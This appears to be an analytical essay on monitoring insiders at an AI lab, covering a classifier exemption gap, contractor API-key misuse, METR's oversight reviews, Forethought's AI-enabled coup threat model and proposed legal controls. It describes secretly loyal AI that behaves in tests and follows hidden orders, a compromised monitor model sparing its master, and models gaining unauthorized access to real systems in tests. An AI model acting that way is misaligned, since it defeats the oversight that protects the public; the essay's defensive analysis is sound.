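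Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the workers had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could serve either medicine or weapons, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short.

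That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest on red-teaming, where a spy would most likely have been. A malicious red-teamer's questions would look like normal work. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts was malicious, a random sample of 30 had about an 8 percent chance of including it. If ten were malicious, the chance of including at least one was only about 57 percent.

A worker could also have spread a project over hundreds of these short conversations, since the workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. To find such a project, reviewers would need to group the transcripts by worker and compare them, as cross-request detection does for customers.

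Anthropic made an exemption for a small group, but a setting extended it to everyone on the same system, including 50,000 people Anthropic had not decided to exempt. This did not require a customer to deceive anyone or a manager to approve a bad request. When Anthropic wrote its previous risk report in February, it had not considered these platforms a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of that period's risk from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist.

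Counting flags could have revealed the problem much sooner. A working classifier that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 100,000 would produce about 1,330 false flags in 133 million exchanges, so months with no flags would be a clear sign that it was off. A lab could also make every exemption expire unless someone renews it, and ensure that turning off blocking doesn't also turn off recording.

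In a second failure on these platforms, a few contractors deliberately exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took customer data or model weights (the files that make up a model). The quick response is to Anthropic's credit, but it depended on the tip.

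### How far outsiders can trust the monitoring

METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring more closely than any other outside group has in public. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. Those included simple ways to turn the monitoring off, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

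In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

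The review was about dangerous models rather than dangerous employees, but Anthropic would need much of the same monitoring to catch either. It was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, which is some evidence of good faith. However, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften criticism without being asked.

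METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and has no veto over their risk analysis.

But access to evidence does not include the right to publish it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern when the evidence is about speeding up AI research. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about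 facts they can't see.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the labs, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR had already published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's monitoring and would do so again. Still, METR has no power to compel Anthropic to do anything beyond informing the public.

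Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, has had even less success getting evidence. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that nobody could check Anthropic's assurances while the company withheld the logs. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other cases.

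### Could a few insiders seize power?

Sabotage, theft and weapons are ordinary reasons to monitor employees. The research organisation Forethought has studied a more extreme danger. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

As with abuses by a government agency, AI could remove the need for cooperation, in this case from soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought describes three ways this could help someone seize power. Leaders could deploy AI workers that obey only them. They could build secretly loyal systems that behave properly in tests and follow hidden orders later. Or they could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military systems.

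Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. Suppose a lab's chief executive restricts its best model to a small circle, citing security. The circle replaces most of the research staff with obedient AI systems, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. If the army later buys robots controlled by these models, the executive commands part of the army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so controlling part of the armed forces might be enough.

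If nobody else can see the orders an executive gives these systems, nobody can object to them. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against senior executives, including controls on who can access a model without guardrails. It also recommends sharing strong capabilities among several independent groups so that they aren't limited to a few people.

One objection is that no such AI exists. Forethought says the danger depends on capabilities far beyond those of 2025, and it discusses systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. AI systems have since become much better at hacking, but breaking into a simulated company is still a long way from controlling a country. Anthropic's internal model also seems to have been only modestly ahead of what people outside the company could use in mid-2026. Model 2 could find the cause of 62.8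 percent of a set of difficult research problems from inside the company, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, which selected partners could already use. By thezvi's estimate, the difference on Anthropic's general index of ability was equal to about a month of progress.

Those figures make a coup by Anthropic's executives very unlikely in 2026. They don't justify waiting to add controls until one becomes possible, because an executive who already had an overwhelming private advantage would be well placed to resist them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power, but thinks one person would struggle to remove some of them, such as government oversight. Most of these controls would also help against a spy or a disgruntled engineer, so a lab can justify them without accepting the coup argument.

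### What insiders need, and what watching them costs

The four questions used for testers and governments have different answers for contractors, researchers and executives. Contractors who rate answers have no evident need for secrecy from the lab that pays them, and few of them need dangerous models. Researchers need models without refusals for some safety tests, which filters can make impossible but keeping a record doesn't prevent. Executives need to keep plans and personnel matters from most of their staff, but a sealed record that only an outside body can open would keep those confidential.

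The answers to the other two questions weigh heavily against exempting any insider. The people best placed to monitor staff work for the same company, and usually answer to the same chief executive. An insider who abused this access might have the strongest model in existence with no refusals, and perhaps the ability to copy the weights, which is much more than a thief gets from a stolen customer account.

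Monitoring insiders can slow research. The 757 flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams suggest how often a classifier flags legitimate work. Requiring approval for every action would slow research more. If 1,000 employees each needed a colleague's approval for 20 actions a day, at five minutes each, the approvals would take about 1,670 hours a day, the full working time of more than 200 people. A lab can avoid most of this delay by logging ordinary research without blocking it and requiring approval only for rare, dangerous actions, such as copying weights or giving someone a helpful-only model.

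Staff privacy is a stronger objection. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people as well as models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Employees now use AI for much of their work, so their prompts may include a complaint about a manager, a question about pregnancy leave or a draft letter to a regulator. A company does not need to search for any of these to protect its models.

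Monitoring could also give power to the people who control it. An executive who can search every employee's prompts can find out who has doubts and who is talking to a journalist. That access would help someone planning a coup much more than it would hinder them. The model that searches the logs could also be compromised. If it were secretly loyal to someone, it might not flag that person's requests. Using an older model or another company's model for part of the search would reduce that risk, though logs sent to another company could leak.

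A safer design would record the same information about executives and staff, but give executives no special power to search the records. Searches would look for serious dangers on a published list, and an outside body would have to approve any search for a named employee. Managers would have no access to reports made to a regulator or the board.

### Controls that could bind an executive

The running fingerprint described for customer-held logs would also show whether anyone had altered a lab's internal record, provided an outside body holds the latest value. It can't reveal a request that was never logged. To detect unlogged requests, an auditor could compare the log with the work done by the lab's computers. Suppose the chips ran for a total of a million hours in a week and the log accounts for 990,000 of them. The missing 10,000 hours may be failed jobs or a hidden project. If one copy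 of a model needs eight chips running continuously, the gap could hide about seven copies. Nobody could hide the millions of copies in Forethought's most extreme cases this way, but an auditor could easily miss one executive asking one model for advice.

Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to model weights, one of ten security controls that ai.rud.is lists. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-person rule has one. The protection depends on the approvers being independent, and a chief executive who can dismiss both may be able to pressure them. For the most dangerous permissions, at least one approver should therefore answer to someone outside the company's management.

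*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives. Anthropic's current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company says no frontier developer meets the recommended standard.

Outside auditors need a right of access that management can't withdraw. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, may request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so by August. Anthropic did give a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and code and ask it to review a draft. In 24 minutes, the model produced several criticisms that Anthropic published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident from which the public could have learned a lot about how its models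 behave. The review was a useful check, but Anthropic built the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what to publish.

Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit misses. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the public, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so most of the 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's vendors would not qualify. European whistleblower law is broader and can protect contractors and suppliers' staff. Neither law helps if AI systems have taken over the work and no human colleague knows enough to report a danger.

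SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must send summaries of their risk assessments to California's emergency-services office, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about models that the public can't buy. But the companies write the assessments themselves, the public does not see the summaries, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits the coup argument badly. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but an attack that an executive directs would not naturally fit that description.

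In Europe, labs that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect their models against insiders and to report serious incidents. The AI Act, which underlies the code, mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exclusion might cover Model 2. But a regulator could argue that Claude models write most of the code in Anthropic's products, so a stronger internal model that takes over that work is essential to what the company sells.

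A legislature could require each lab to tell a regulator which internal model is its strongest, how many people can use that model without refusals or filters, and how much of the lab's computing use can't be traced through its logs. These reports wouldn't reveal employees' prompts or trade secrets of much value to a rival. The regulator would know to ask for an explanation if the number of people with unrestricted access jumped to 50,000 or fell to three.
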